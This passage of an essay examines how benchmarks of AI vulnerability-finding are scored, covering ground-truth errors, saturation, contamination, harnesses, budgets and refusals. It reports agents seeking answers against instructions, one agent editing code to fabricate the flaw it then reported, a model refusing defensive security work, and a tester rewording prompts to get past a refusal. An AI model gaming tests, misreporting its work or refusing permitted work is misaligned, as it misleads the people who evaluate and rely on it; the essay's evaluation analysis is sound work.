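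Finally, the formula assumes that every finding is real, and some of Echo's were not. The models had rated 55 of the 121 findings as high or critical in severity, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. According to Smith, 31 were as serious as the models had said, 11 worked but did less damage, and 13 did not work. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, so a few of the 13 may be real flaws that it failed to exploit. Echo did not test the 66 lower-rated findings this way. If they failed at the same rate, about 16 more would be false.

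False findings inflate the estimate in two ways. They add to the number of distinct flaws, and because models seldom make the same mistake, most false findings also add to the number of flaws reported by only one model, which the formula squares. The table shows how the estimate changes if all the false findings came from single models, and if ten pairs of single-model findings were really duplicates.

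| Change to Echo's figures | Distinct flaws | Found by one, two and three models | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 100, 20, 1 | 288 |
| Remove the 13 that did not work | 108 | 87, 20, 1 | 234 |
| Remove those 13 and 16 others | 92 | 71, 20, 1 | 176 |
| Merge ten pairs of duplicates | 111 | 80, 30, 1 | 182 |
| Remove 29 and merge ten pairs | 82 | 51, 30, 1 | 111 |

The estimated share of flaws that all three models missed falls from 58% in the first row to 26% in the last, so the figure of 288 is too unreliable to use as a denominator for recall. Even in the last row, though, 29 flaws remain undiscovered, and a tester who treated Echo's list as complete would miss them.

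### Adding newly confirmed flaws

When a model reports a real flaw that is missing from the ground truth, adding it changes the recall of every model tested so far.

Suppose a corpus has 20 known flaws and an older model finds 15 of them, for a recall of 75%. A newer model also finds 15 of them, plus 5 real flaws that nobody had listed. The tester adds those 5, bringing the list to 25. The newer model's recall rises to 80% and the older model's falls to 60%, so the two models go from being tied to being 20 percentage points apart.

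The lead may be genuine, but the tester can't tell without rechecking the older model's reports. Some that were counted as false alarms may describe the same five flaws, or others that belong on the list. If the tester checks unmatched reports only from the newest model, the list gradually fills with that model's finds, and the benchmark develops the same bias as a corpus taken from Mythos.

A fair update therefore requires the tester to keep every model's full reports, check the unmatched findings by the same standard and recalculate all the scores. That can be a lot of work. In Appen's test, Mistral Medium 3.5 produced 586 findings against a list of 141, and up to 474 of them could be false positives. Appen has started checking all the models' findings, and Sinanan-Singh warns that this could change the results considerably.

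Vercel avoids the problem by never adding to the list it uses for recall. This keeps old and new recall scores comparable, but a model gets no recall credit for finding a vulnerability the original reviewers missed. Either approach is reasonable if the tester says which version of the list each score refers to, since 75% recall on the old list is a different result from 75% on the new one.

### When models find nearly everything

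A benchmark is saturated when the best models find nearly everything on its list, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford University's yearly AI Index that tests designed to stay difficult for years now become saturated within months.

XBOW had this problem in April 2026. Its benchmark has two versions, one in which the model can read the application's source code and one in which it can't. Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 had done with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler declared that version of the benchmark dead.

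XBOW's choice of flaws probably contributed to the near-perfect score. The company had already found every flaw in the benchmark once, and in the web cases every flaw was visible in the code. The score therefore shows that GPT-5.5, working inside XBOW's system, could find and exploit almost every flaw of a kind that XBOW already knew how to find. The applications may still have had other flaws.

A saturated test can still separate a strong model from a weaker one. In May, Ziegler reported that Mythos Preview missed 55% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when both had the source code, and 42% fewer without it. But percentages like these can make small differences look large. If one model misses 20 of 200 flaws and another misses 9, the second misses 55% fewer, though its recall is only 5.5 percentage points higher (95.5% rather than 90%). If two models miss 4 and 3 flaws, the comparison depends on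 a single flaw, and one unlucky run or mistake in the answer key could reverse it.

Changing the task can make the same code difficult again. Automated systems had solved up to 96% of XBOW's public applications when they only had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Appen asked models to identify all the flaws its experts had listed in 41 of those applications, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4% of them.

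BB Arena, which also sells practice systems for training AI models, made its test harder by requiring models to complete a whole attack. According to its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a model gets credit for a case only if it completes all four stages without seeing the source code. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of 100 cases, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Grok 4.6 was only one case behind, so even this test could not clearly separate the top two.

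A developer whose private benchmark is saturated can also replace the easy flaws with ones that current models miss, which introduces another selection bias. If each model had only one attempt, some of the misses were bad luck, and the same models will do better on those flaws when they try again. A new model will seem to have improved for the same reason, unless the developer reruns the old models on the new corpus.

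## Keeping the test secret and what outsiders can then check

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers, either in training or during the run. Both kinds of exposure are called contamination. Keeping the test secret prevents some contamination, but it also stops other people from checking the result.

### How answers reach a model

Most test bugs have a published fix that may be in a model's training data. Testers usually respond by choosing bugs that became public after that data ended, as Cooper believed he had done. This protection expires as companies release new models. A bug published in May can't be in training data that ended in March, but it may be in the next model's.

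Another option is to disguise the code so that a model no longer recognises the project. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) proposes renaming functions and variables, rearranging files and altering comments. Someone then has to check that the changes haven't removed the flaw or made the code harder to follow, and a model may still recognise a well-known project from what the code does.

The project's version history may also contain the fix. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) replace the history with a new one containing only the vulnerable version. They also store the answer key separately, where the agent cannot open it. These steps are easy, but they don't help if another copy of the repaired code remains on the test machine.

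A model with web access can find the same fix without the history. Le and colleagues say that search engines index public bug reports and security notices within hours. They switch off the agent's search tools, but warn that this is not enough if the agent can still reach the network another way. Cutting the whole test environment off from the network is safest, but it makes the test less realistic, because a human auditor would look up how an unfamiliar library works.

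Some tests need web access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a known flaw in a third-party component affected the project that used it, so the models had to look the flaw up. The researchers removed the version history but left web access on, because their own annotators had written the answers and nobody had put them online. They also checked whether the models had memorised the discussions the cases came from, and found no meaningful evidence of it. But they have now released their data, so if anyone repeats the test with web access, the models may find the answers online.

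Agents under test have sometimes looked for answers against their instructions. In the worst case reported in Compagna's *Agent Security League* (2026), this raised a security score from 1.5% to 64%. Endor Labs, the code-security company where Compagna works, found that stricter instructions mostly stopped agents from using version history, but not from recalling answers from training.

Testers can also leak a test by running it. Every call to a commercial model sends the code to the provider's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the provider could store the test and later train on it. A tester can choose a provider that promises not to, but has to trust the promise, and the terms can change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to them for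 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements ruled out storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Anthropic does not train on this data, logs any human access and deletes almost all of it after 30 days.

Testers can avoid the problem by running a model on their own computers, but only if the model can be downloaded. Scale AI, which sells training data and ranks models on private tests, instead excludes models that may have been exposed to its questions in earlier runs. A developer who wants to try every new model from the same few companies can't exclude models this way.

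An audit prompt contains the code but not the list of flaws. The provider's logs will include some correct reports, but nothing marks them as correct. A judge model is a bigger risk because the tester normally sends it the answer key along with the report. If one company supplies both the judge and a model under test, it receives both the questions and the answers. This happened when Cooper used Claude Opus to judge Claude models, though it did no harm because the bugs were already public.

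### Solutions that models remembered

On 16 November 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Endor Labs published its results for the model in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original fix from training. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, counted 16 cases of recall for the previous version.

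Endor Labs uses SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests how well agents write code rather than how well they audit it. Each of its 200 tasks starts from a past security fix in an open-source Python project. The creators cut out the code that the fix affected and ask an agent to write it back from a description that reads like a request for a new feature. The agent isn't told that the code once had a flaw, so the task is only loosely one of fixing code. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works and whether it avoids the old flaw. After the removals, 64.8% of Fable 5.2's solutions worked and 36.9% were also secure.

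Compagna (2026), in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*, describes how Endor Labs looks for recall. Software flags a solution for closer inspection if any of these checks raises suspicion:

- the record of what the agent did shows it consulting an existing fix
- the solution is at least 90% similar to the original fix, or overlaps with at least 70% of its security-related part
- the solution contains copied comments, unusual wording or a CVE number that the agent never received
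- the solution passes a test that demands details almost nobody could guess

An AI model then reviews each flagged case step by step and decides whether the agent could have worked out the solution from the code it had.

Compagna describes some very convincing evidence, including a case where a model reproduced the original developers' comments about which file types a browser may display, though nothing in the task mentioned them. Other solutions repeated comments hundreds of characters long.

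But identical code does not always mean that a model remembered the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a two-line solution that matched the original character for character, and Endor Labs cleared it because the task and the surrounding code left only one sensible way to write those lines. Endor Labs also cleared the model's six other flagged solutions. Failing to flag a remembered fix is a harder mistake to catch, since a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write the code differently. In 12 of the 17 violations that Endor Labs confirmed for Fable 5.1, the model had started from remembered code and then changed it. Endor Labs now checks the agent's successive edits as well as the final version. The figure of 63 is therefore a judgement, made largely by another model, and could be too high or too low.

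Counting remembered solutions can change which model ranks first. With those solutions counted as successes, Claude Opus 5 wrote secure code in 46.4% of tasks and Fable 5.1 in 41.3%. With them counted as failures, Compagna gives Opus 5 32.4% and Fable 5.1 37.4%. The models might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the solutions. If Endor Labs identified the remembered solutions correctly, Opus 5's score without help from memory is therefore between 32.4% and 46.4%, and Fable 5.1's is between 37.4% and 41.3%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't establish which model is better at the task.

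Recall would be even harder to detect in an audit. A tester can compare a patch with the original line by line, but every correct report of a flaw names the same function and mistake, whether the model remembered the flaw or worked it out. Only a slip, such as an unprompted CVE number or a phrase from the security notice, would reveal recall.

### Three designs

DeepsecBench, N-Day-Bench and BB Arena each try to prevent contamination in a different way.

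| Benchmark | Cases | Source of the flaws | What stays secret | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepsecBench | 50 files, 231 findings | A public project just before many fixes | Project, version, files and findings | Three, with the median published |
| N-Day-Bench | 47 in April 2026 | GitHub security advisories, with new ones each month | Nothing permanently | One |
| BB Arena | 100 practice systems | The operator's own research | The practice systems | One, plus a retry |

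N-Day-Bench's answers are public, so it is meant to use flaws too recent to be in the models' training data. Its name comes from "n-day", security jargon for a flaw that has been public for some number of days. The blog AI Beat (2026) approves of drawing cases from security advisories, because they reflect what people actually find and report, including many unglamorous web flaws. It also warns that a score from one run on 47 cases can vary a lot, and expects the monthly updates to even this out. Averaging scores over many months will do so, but any one month's score will still depend partly on how hard that month's bugs were.

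New cases are plentiful. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that the company published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual number. But a newly reviewed advisory may describe an old flaw. Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* found that GitHub typically reviewed advisories from a project's own maintainers within a day of publication, while those imported from the US government's vulnerability database often took weeks. A tester who wants bugs from after a model's training should therefore go by the date the flaw or its fix first became public.

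BB Arena built its practice systems itself, so there were no published fixes for a model to learn. To get credit for a step, an agent must also produce proof specific to the copy of the system it is attacking. An agent that remembered an earlier run could not get credit by reusing the old proof, though knowing the method would help. Because the benchmark tests exploitation, its results provide little evidence about auditing.

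BB Arena states that models can't have trained on its private systems, but it also sells similar ones for training. Truong and colleagues object to the same combination at Scale AI, because training data that resembles the test can give a client's model an advantage even if the model never trained on the test. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has affected BB Arena's scores without knowing who bought the training systems and how closely those systems resemble the 100 in the benchmark.

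### Does low recall rule out memorisation?

Vercel released DeepsecBench in July 2026 and keeps secret which project it uses, but the project is open source. The code and fixes are public, so they may have ended up in a model's training data unintentionally. Vercel argues that this hasn't happened to any great extent, because a model that recited memorised fixes would find nearly all of the 231 flaws. The best model found 30.7%, and 20 of the 25 configurations found less than 20%.

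This is good evidence that no model had memorised the whole list, but a model could have memorised part of it. Endor Labs attributed 33 of Claude Fable 5's solutions on a 200-task benchmark to memorisation. If a model had memorised the same share of DeepsecBench's findings, it would report about 38 flaws without any auditing. Its recall would be 16.5%, higher than that of 19 of the 25 configurations. The two tasks are too different for this to be an estimate of what happened, but it shows that low recall doesn't rule out a lot of memorisation.

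The argument does set an upper limit of 71 on the flaws the best model could have reported from memory, because it found 71 in total. That limit is far too high to be useful for comparing models, as the top two were only six findings apart.

Vercel could test for memory more directly by disguising the code, as Compagna proposes, and running the models again. If a model found far fewer flaws in the disguised version, it had probably recognised the original. Vercel could also check whether each model did better on flaws whose fixes appeared before its training data ended. Outsiders can do neither without knowing which project Vercel used. They can check that 71 out of 231 is 30.7%, but not whether the 231 findings are real. An independent check would help, because Vercel sells access to the models it ranks and promotes its own scanning tool alongside the results.

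### Why a secret bug has a short life

Testers can avoid published fixes by using their own unpublished bugs, as Lebovic did. But if the software has other users, the tester should report the bug so the maintainers can fix it, since an attacker may otherwise find it first. Normally the tester reports it privately, and both sides keep the details secret until a fix is ready. The fix is then published, often with a CVE number and a description of the flaw, which reveals the answer to the test.

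The same thing happens when a test finds unexpected flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (June 2026) describes tests of how well AI models can attack real systems. The tests uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Irregular then had to take through disclosure with the affected companies.

Even testers who don't disclose the bugs in their benchmarks may not keep them secret for long. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures that involve several organisations, because people with AI tools are now auditing the same widely used code. Some of these people will presumably find the bugs that testers are withholding.

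A flaw in private code can stay secret longer. The company behind the product that Saplin tested could repair the exposed key without announcing it and keep the old version as a test case. Systems built for testing can also stay secret for years, since nobody depends on them. But in both cases, outsiders cannot judge how realistic the flaws are.

After a bug becomes public, it is still a fair test for models whose training data ended earlier, as long as they have no web access. A developer can therefore keep using old cases by recording when each one became public and leaving it out when testing models that may have trained on it. The drawback is that an older and a newer model may then have few cases in common.

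### The arguments for public and private tests

SusVibes shows the advantages of a public test as well as the problem. Because its tasks and the software for running them are public, Endor Labs could repeat some of the original experiments. With one agent and model, it got working code in 44.0% of tasks, matching the published figure. With another agent and the same model, it got 55.0%, compared with 61.0% in the original paper. Compagna attributes this difference mainly to chance.

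Endor Labs also found mistakes that the creators had missed. In 21 of the 200 tasks, the security tests were so strict that a valid solution would normally fail, for instance because it worded an error message differently. Endor Labs stopped scoring these tasks and used them as traps, since an agent that passes one has probably seen the original fix. If DeepsecBench's list contains similar mistakes, only Vercel can find them.

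The argument for keeping a test secret is that public tests become less reliable over time. Truong and colleagues mention an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones. They also use economic theory to argue that hiding a test changes what developers do, because a company that can't train its model on the questions has to make the model better in general.

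That second argument matters less for an individual's private benchmark, because no AI company has much to gain from doing well on a test that few people have heard of. An individual mainly needs secrecy to prevent accidental exposure. Keeping the answers off the web and out of training data is enough for that, and there is little reason to hide how the test works.

Truong and colleagues recommend a similar division for benchmarks in general. They would keep the content private and publish the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. This compromise is sensible, but they treat the rule for matching answers to the key as private content, and for security audits that rule should be public. Readers need it to interpret a recall figure, and knowing that a report must give the right location and cause doesn't help a model find the flaw.

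Supporters of full openness would deal with contamination by continually adding new cases, as N-Day-Bench does. That suits a project with a steady supply of bugs and the time to prepare them. A developer with 20 carefully chosen bugs could make them all unusable for future tests by publishing them.

### What a tester can open to checking

The harness, prompts and settings are the easiest things to publish. Outsiders can then see whether the harness deletes the version history, cuts off the network and gives every model the same instructions. They can also run it on their own bugs to see whether the ranking holds on other code. They still can't confirm the original scores, or even that the tester used the published version to produce them.

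A tester can also prove that the cases existed before the run and haven't changed since, without revealing them. This relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches. For each case, the tester puts the vulnerable code, the answer and the matching rule into one file, adds a long random string, and publishes

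C = H(r ‖ m)

where m is the file, r is the random string, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function. When the case no longer needs to be secret, the tester releases m and r. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with C.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the file held only code from a public project, an outsider could hash each version of the project until a hash matched C. The tester should also make a separate hash for each case, so that cases can be released one at a time, and publish the hashes somewhere that independently records the date.

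Suppose a developer publishes hashes of 20 test cases, tests a new model and reports that it found 15 of the 20 bugs. If the developer later releases only the 18 cases that support its claim, anyone can see that two are missing. If the developer changes an answer so that a missed bug counts as found, the hash won't match. But a dishonest developer could prepare several sets of hashes under different names and reveal only the most favorable one. Hashes also can't show that the flaws are real or that a particular model wrote the reports. Hashing the reports right after each run helps a little, because the developer then can't edit them unnoticed after the scores are published.

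Outsiders can check much more once the tester releases expired cases. With the code, the answer key and the models' original reports, they can look for mistakes in the ground truth and rescore every report. They can also rerun any models that are still available, although newer models may have learned the answers by then. The tester should decide in advance which cases to release, for example every case whose fix has been public for six months, rather than choose those with favorable results. Checking old cases gives only indirect evidence about the current ones, which may be harder or less carefully prepared.

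A tester who wants the current cases checked must show them to a third party. Truong and colleagues cite NIST's face recognition tests as a model. NIST keeps the test data to itself, runs every company's software under the same conditions, publishes detailed results and has no commercial stake in who wins. Outsiders therefore know that an organisation independent of the companies obtained the scores, but they still have to trust its competence. A similar body testing commercial language models over the internet would also be sending its questions to the companies that make the models.

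Google DeepMind is trying to remove that last weakness. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for private benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can run a secret test on a secret model without showing either side the other's material. Outsiders would have to trust the environment, but the test would no longer pass through the provider's ordinary logs.

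Individual developers can do a simpler version of this by giving the corpus and harness to one other person, who runs the test and publishes the scores separately. If the scores agree, the result is "reproduced" in ACM's sense, since the second tester used the original materials. However, one more person then knows the answers. Any mistake in the answer key will also affect both sets of scores unless the second tester checks the bugs too.

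## What the model is shown, the tools around it and the money spent

Two testers using the same model, bugs and answer key can still get very different scores, because the score also depends on how much code the model has to search, what the harness does for it and the tester's budget.

### From one function to a whole repository

The task is easiest when the model is given only the function that contains the flaw. AISLE tested models this way in its reply to the Mythos announcement, as Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function in a single request, without tools. It also told them that the function handles credentials arriving over the network and that one length value comes from the incoming packet. All eight models found the overflow, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

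The remark about the length revealed much of the answer, because the flaw is that an attacker can set this length higher than the buffer can hold. But the models still had to recognize that nothing in the function prevents this, and they also calculated how much room was left in the buffer. They did worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which involves comparisons that go wrong when two numbers are very far apart. AISLE's prompts often included hints, such as advice to consider this "wraparound", but only one model explained the whole flaw, and another explained most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

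A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. The perfect score on the faulty version is therefore less impressive, because many of these models would have called the function vulnerable either way.

Semgrep made the task harder by giving five models the whole file and asking them to find the vulnerability. It reported that none of them found either flaw correctly, which is true by its strictest standard. But no model met that standard for the FreeBSD flaw even when given only the one function. The effect of narrowing the code is clearer by a looser standard, which requires a model to put the right function first and explain part of the mechanism. With the whole file, GPT-5.4 met this standard in two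 of eight attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With only the function, Semgrep recorded that both met it in all eight.

These results are consistent with AISLE's. AISLE gave its cheap models the right function and they only had to recognise the flaw in it, while Semgrep's stronger models had to find the function first.

David and Gervais provide the best evidence of what goes wrong in between. In their 54 attempts with whole files, the models submitted 53 candidate reports, of which only six matched the intended flaw. Most of the others described something else in the file that looked suspicious. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE showed it the function, but missed it in all three attempts with the full files. It instead reported problems with names, sequence numbers and freed memory in the same code. The two tests may have used different versions of Kimi K2, but a small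 version change is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Models can miss a flaw even when they are given relatively little code. The shortest file in David and Gervais's test, from the Linux kernel, had 518 lines, and no model found its flaw. The flaw was that two settings that should match could differ, and the damage happened in other parts of the kernel, which the models did not have. Showing a model less code can therefore hide a flaw as well as expose it. A tester who supplies exactly the right code has used knowledge of the flaw to choose it, as Heelan did when he limited the code to three levels of function calls.

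Fort accepted that AISLE's scores were an upper limit on what the models could do unaided. He argued that a good harness would narrow the code down by itself, and built a simple one to test this. *System Over Model* describes a program that goes through a project one file at a time. A model first writes a briefing on the file, covering where untrusted input enters and which buffers have a fixed size. A second request asks the model to look for flaws using the briefing, and further requests ask it to try to reject the findings.

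With this harness, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the whole 1,653-line file, and they did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three of its runs, compared with two partial finds in eight attempts using Semgrep's plain prompt. The harness improved results greatly, but Fort already knew the flaw when he built it, and a briefing that lists fixed-size buffers and untrusted inputs is well suited to finding this kind of overflow.

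AISLE then ran the harness on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort sorted them by the program's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including one that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years. AISLE's tests and scans that weekend cost under $100 in total.

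This is good evidence that cheap models can find some real flaws in a large project, but it does not show that they would have found the Mythos flaw there. Fort argues that scanning a whole directory gives the same result as scanning the one file, since the program treats each file separately. But he reviewed only the highest-ranked findings, and he does not say where a report of the Mythos flaw would have ranked.

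### What a harness does

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Project Glasswing partner, tested Mythos Preview and built a harness to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains the design in unusual detail.

A harness first determines which code the model examines. Anthropic had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and started with the highest-rated files. Fort's program reads everything. Cloudflare has several agents map the project and list the kinds of attack that could apply to it, including some specific to that project.

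The harness also supplies tools, but adding more doesn't necessarily help. Cloudflare's agents had access to Semgrep's conventional scanner and did not use it at all in a month. The biggest improvement came from giving the agents an isolated environment where they could compile pieces of the code and try to crash them.

Splitting up an audit matters because long sessions become unreliable. Cloudflare began with about 450 lines of instructions for running an entire audit in one session, with separate agents for research, bug hunting and checking. After about an hour, the session filled the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), and the model started to lose track of bugs it had already found. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. Cloudflare now stores the findings in a database, gives each agent one narrow task and keeps each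 agent's use of the context window below a quarter.

A separate agent then checks each finding by trying to disprove it. Cloudflare also requires a working test that triggers the flaw in the original code, because agents had sometimes edited the code to make their attack succeed and then reported the flaw they had created.

The search also needs a limit. Cloudflare limits the number of tasks for each project and adds passes over areas that the first pass barely covered. Each extra pass costs roughly half as much as the first. David and Gervais also limit time, tool calls and text, so a model that reads slowly and widely could hit one of these limits before it reached the flaw.

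A small mistake in the harness can look like a weakness in the model. Cloudflare found that some connection errors arrived as ordinary text in an apparently successful response, so its software recorded a failed task as finished. A benchmark harness with the same mistake would record a network failure as a missed vulnerability. Semgrep avoided this by counting empty responses separately. This mattered for DeepSeek R1, which returned nothing in three of its eight whole-file attempts on the FreeBSD flaw.

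Written instructions can matter as much as software. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the harness the same and changed only the "playbook", a set of instructions for carrying out an audit. One agent attempted past cases, another compared its reports with the answers, and a third rewrote the playbook. The researchers developed the playbook on 813 older vulnerabilities and tested it on 371 newer ones. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex found and exploited 4 of the newer ones without a playbook and 23 with one, which is still only 6.2%. Because the score required a working exploit, some of the improvement may have come from better attacks rather than better auditing.

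### How far the harness changes the score

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares three ways of running Claude Opus 4.8 on the same open-source projects. In the first, the model received a detailed prompt on what to look for and how to search. The second was Claude Security, Anthropic's harness for finding flaws. The third was Semgrep Multimodal, which Semgrep sells.

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.8 | Recall | Precision | Cost per true find |
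|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security | 12.2% | 63.6% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 43.5% | 69.4% | $0.62 |

Semgrep's explanation is plausible. Its harness uses conventional program analysis to list every endpoint, or place where an application accepts requests, and gives these to the model one at a time. Models left to search by themselves missed up to 90% of the endpoints. Once models looked at the right code, they judged it about equally well in all three harnesses, which is why precision barely changed.

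Semgrep's harness was cheaper per find than the prompt but almost three times as expensive to run. Multiplying recall by the cost per find gives the total spending for each 100 known flaws, which is about $10 for the prompt and $27 for the harness. A tester with $27 could run the prompt two or three times and combine the results, but this might not find many more flaws, because in Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* the leading models found almost the same vulnerabilities every time they scanned the same code.

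Claude Security's $72.55 may also make it look less efficient than it is. Semgrep later noted that the product looks for many kinds of flaw. If the June test counted only the kinds named in Semgrep's prompt, some of the money was spent searching for flaws that didn't count.

Semgrep chose the corpus, wrote the competing prompt and sells the winning harness, so 43.5% is not a neutral result. Semgrep did work on the prompt before this comparison, which reduced its own lead. But the lead also varies between Semgrep's own tests. In *Grounded or Gamed?*, its harness had a recall of 21% per scan and the leading models 15%, a much narrower gap than in June.

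In August, Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses on flaws that let one user open another's records. Sol's highest recall was 6.5 times its lowest, and in one harness it did worse than Mythos, which found 13.9% of the flaws. Semgrep concluded that the harness matters more than the model, since no two models in the test differed by as much. But with Semgrep's standard prompt or a similar basic setup, the best model found 5.7 times as many flaws as the worst (38.2% against 6.7%), so adding one weaker model could have reversed the conclusion.

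A harness can also change which model scores higher, which matters more to someone choosing between them. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 28% and GPT-5.5 scored 20% without Semgrep's harness, on a measure that gives precision and recall equal weight. With the harness, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 53%. These are single runs, so the reversal may be partly chance. Semgrep also wasn't sure how it had run GPT-5.5 without its own harness. The entry in its table reads "Codex (Katie assumes, does not know)", so an outsider is unlikely to be able to reproduce that result.

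Cooper's finding that full agents did not help is fairly consistent with Semgrep's results. Semgrep's harness helps mainly by directing the model where to look, and Cooper had already told his models which file to audit. His agents were also general coding tools, with no special method for finding flaws. But even a specialised harness may not help, since Claude Security, which was built to find flaws, did no better than a prompt in Semgrep's test.

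A benchmark developer can run every model in the same simple harness or run each one in its own company's agent. A shared harness makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the models. Cloudflare, for example, ran other leading models in the harness it had used for Mythos Preview, and those models found a fair number of the same bugs. Using separate agents is closer to how people use the models, but the test then compares combinations of model and agent. Company announcements often report scores for such combinations too. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI's score of 96.7% for GPT-5.6 on a set of hacking exercises depended on a harness and would not hold for the model with just a prompt.

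### Effort settings and budgets

The same model in the same harness can also find more flaws if it reasons for longer. On Vercel's DeepsecBench, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort found 49 of the 231 known flaws (21.2% recall) in 31 minutes for $17.95. At xhigh effort, it found 71 (30.7% recall) in 3 hours and 39 minutes for $55.98.

The first 49 finds cost about 37 cents each, and the 22 additional ones cost $1.73 each, which is still very little for a real vulnerability. Moving Claude Opus 5 from its medium to its maximum setting raised its finds from 57 to 65 and the cost from $31.96 to $127.93, or about $12 per additional find.

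More effort does not always uncover more flaws. GLM-5.2 found 20 at medium effort for $11.09 and 19 at high effort for $51.84. Grok 4.5 cost about half as much at high effort as at medium and found almost as many flaws. Vercel does not explain this, but providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill can depend on how much of the input they still have stored. David and Gervais ignored such discounts in their estimates, which is another reason not to compare costs between benchmarks.

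"Medium" effort has no common meaning across models, so testing two models at that setting doesn't ensure a fair comparison. At medium effort, Opus 5 made 57 finds to Sol's 49 and cost 78% more. At their highest settings in the test, the ranking reversed, with Sol making 71 finds to Opus 5's 65 at less than half the cost.

Comparing them at equal cost answers a more practical question. The table shows which DeepsecBench configuration found the most flaws within each budget.

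| Budget for 50 files | Best configuration | Actual cost | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Grok 4.5, high | $5.60 | 30 |
| $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $17.95 | 49 |
| $30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, xhigh | $24.59 | 53 |
| $40 | Claude Opus 5, medium | $31.96 | 57 |
| $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | $55.98 | 71 |

Four different models rank first, depending on the budget. The differences in the middle of the table are small enough that another set of runs might change the order. The table also doesn't cover running a cheap model several times.

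Repeated runs can make a cheap model competitive, as Semgrep pointed out in April, but they also produce more reports to read. In David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5 cost $60.87 and Kimi K2 cost $3.50, so Kimi K2 could have run the whole test 17 times for the same money. It submitted 21 reports the first time, none of them matching. At that rate, a person would have had more than 350 reports to check, and a budget that counts only the model's fees leaves out the cost of that work.

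A fixed limit on total spending causes a different problem if it stops some models before they have tried every case, as Cooper's $100 limit did to GPT-5.5 Pro. A limit for each case would be better, because even an expensive model would then attempt them all. A case left unfinished at the limit would count as a miss at that price.

The remaining option is to compare each model at its best. This suits someone who wants to know what the models can do and cares less about cost. However, it is hard to know when a model has reached its best. Semgrep roughly doubled the recall of Opus and GPT just by improving its prompt. A developer who has spent months adjusting a harness to one model and then tries a new model in it for an afternoon has probably not seen the new model's best.

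## Refusals, substitutions and changes in the model being served

A tester chooses the harness and the budget, but the provider controls what happens to each request after it arrives. The provider may block the request, pass it to a weaker model, or answer it with a version that has changed since the last test. A leaderboard normally lists the model the tester requested, even though that model may have done only part of the work or none of it.

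### Counting refusals

Vercel published DeepsecBench in July 2026 without a result for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. Vercel explained that Fable 5 declined security work, even for defence. Counting the refusals as misses would have put Fable 5 last, with a recall of 0%. If Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in its place, an option Anthropic offers, Fable 5's row would have shown roughly Opus 4.8's own result of 13 findings out of 231, or 5.6%. Neither figure would have measured how well Fable 5 finds flaws.

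Sometimes the restriction comes from a product rather than the model inside it. Google's Antigravity agent refused eight of Cooper's nine cases, but he could run Gemini models on them by paying for direct access. He writes on *I've done some things* that he first tried removing words such as "exploitable" from the prompt, but Antigravity still refused, so he left it out of the ranking. If he had included it and counted refusals as misses, it could have scored at most 1 of 9, and readers might have concluded that Gemini was bad at finding bugs.

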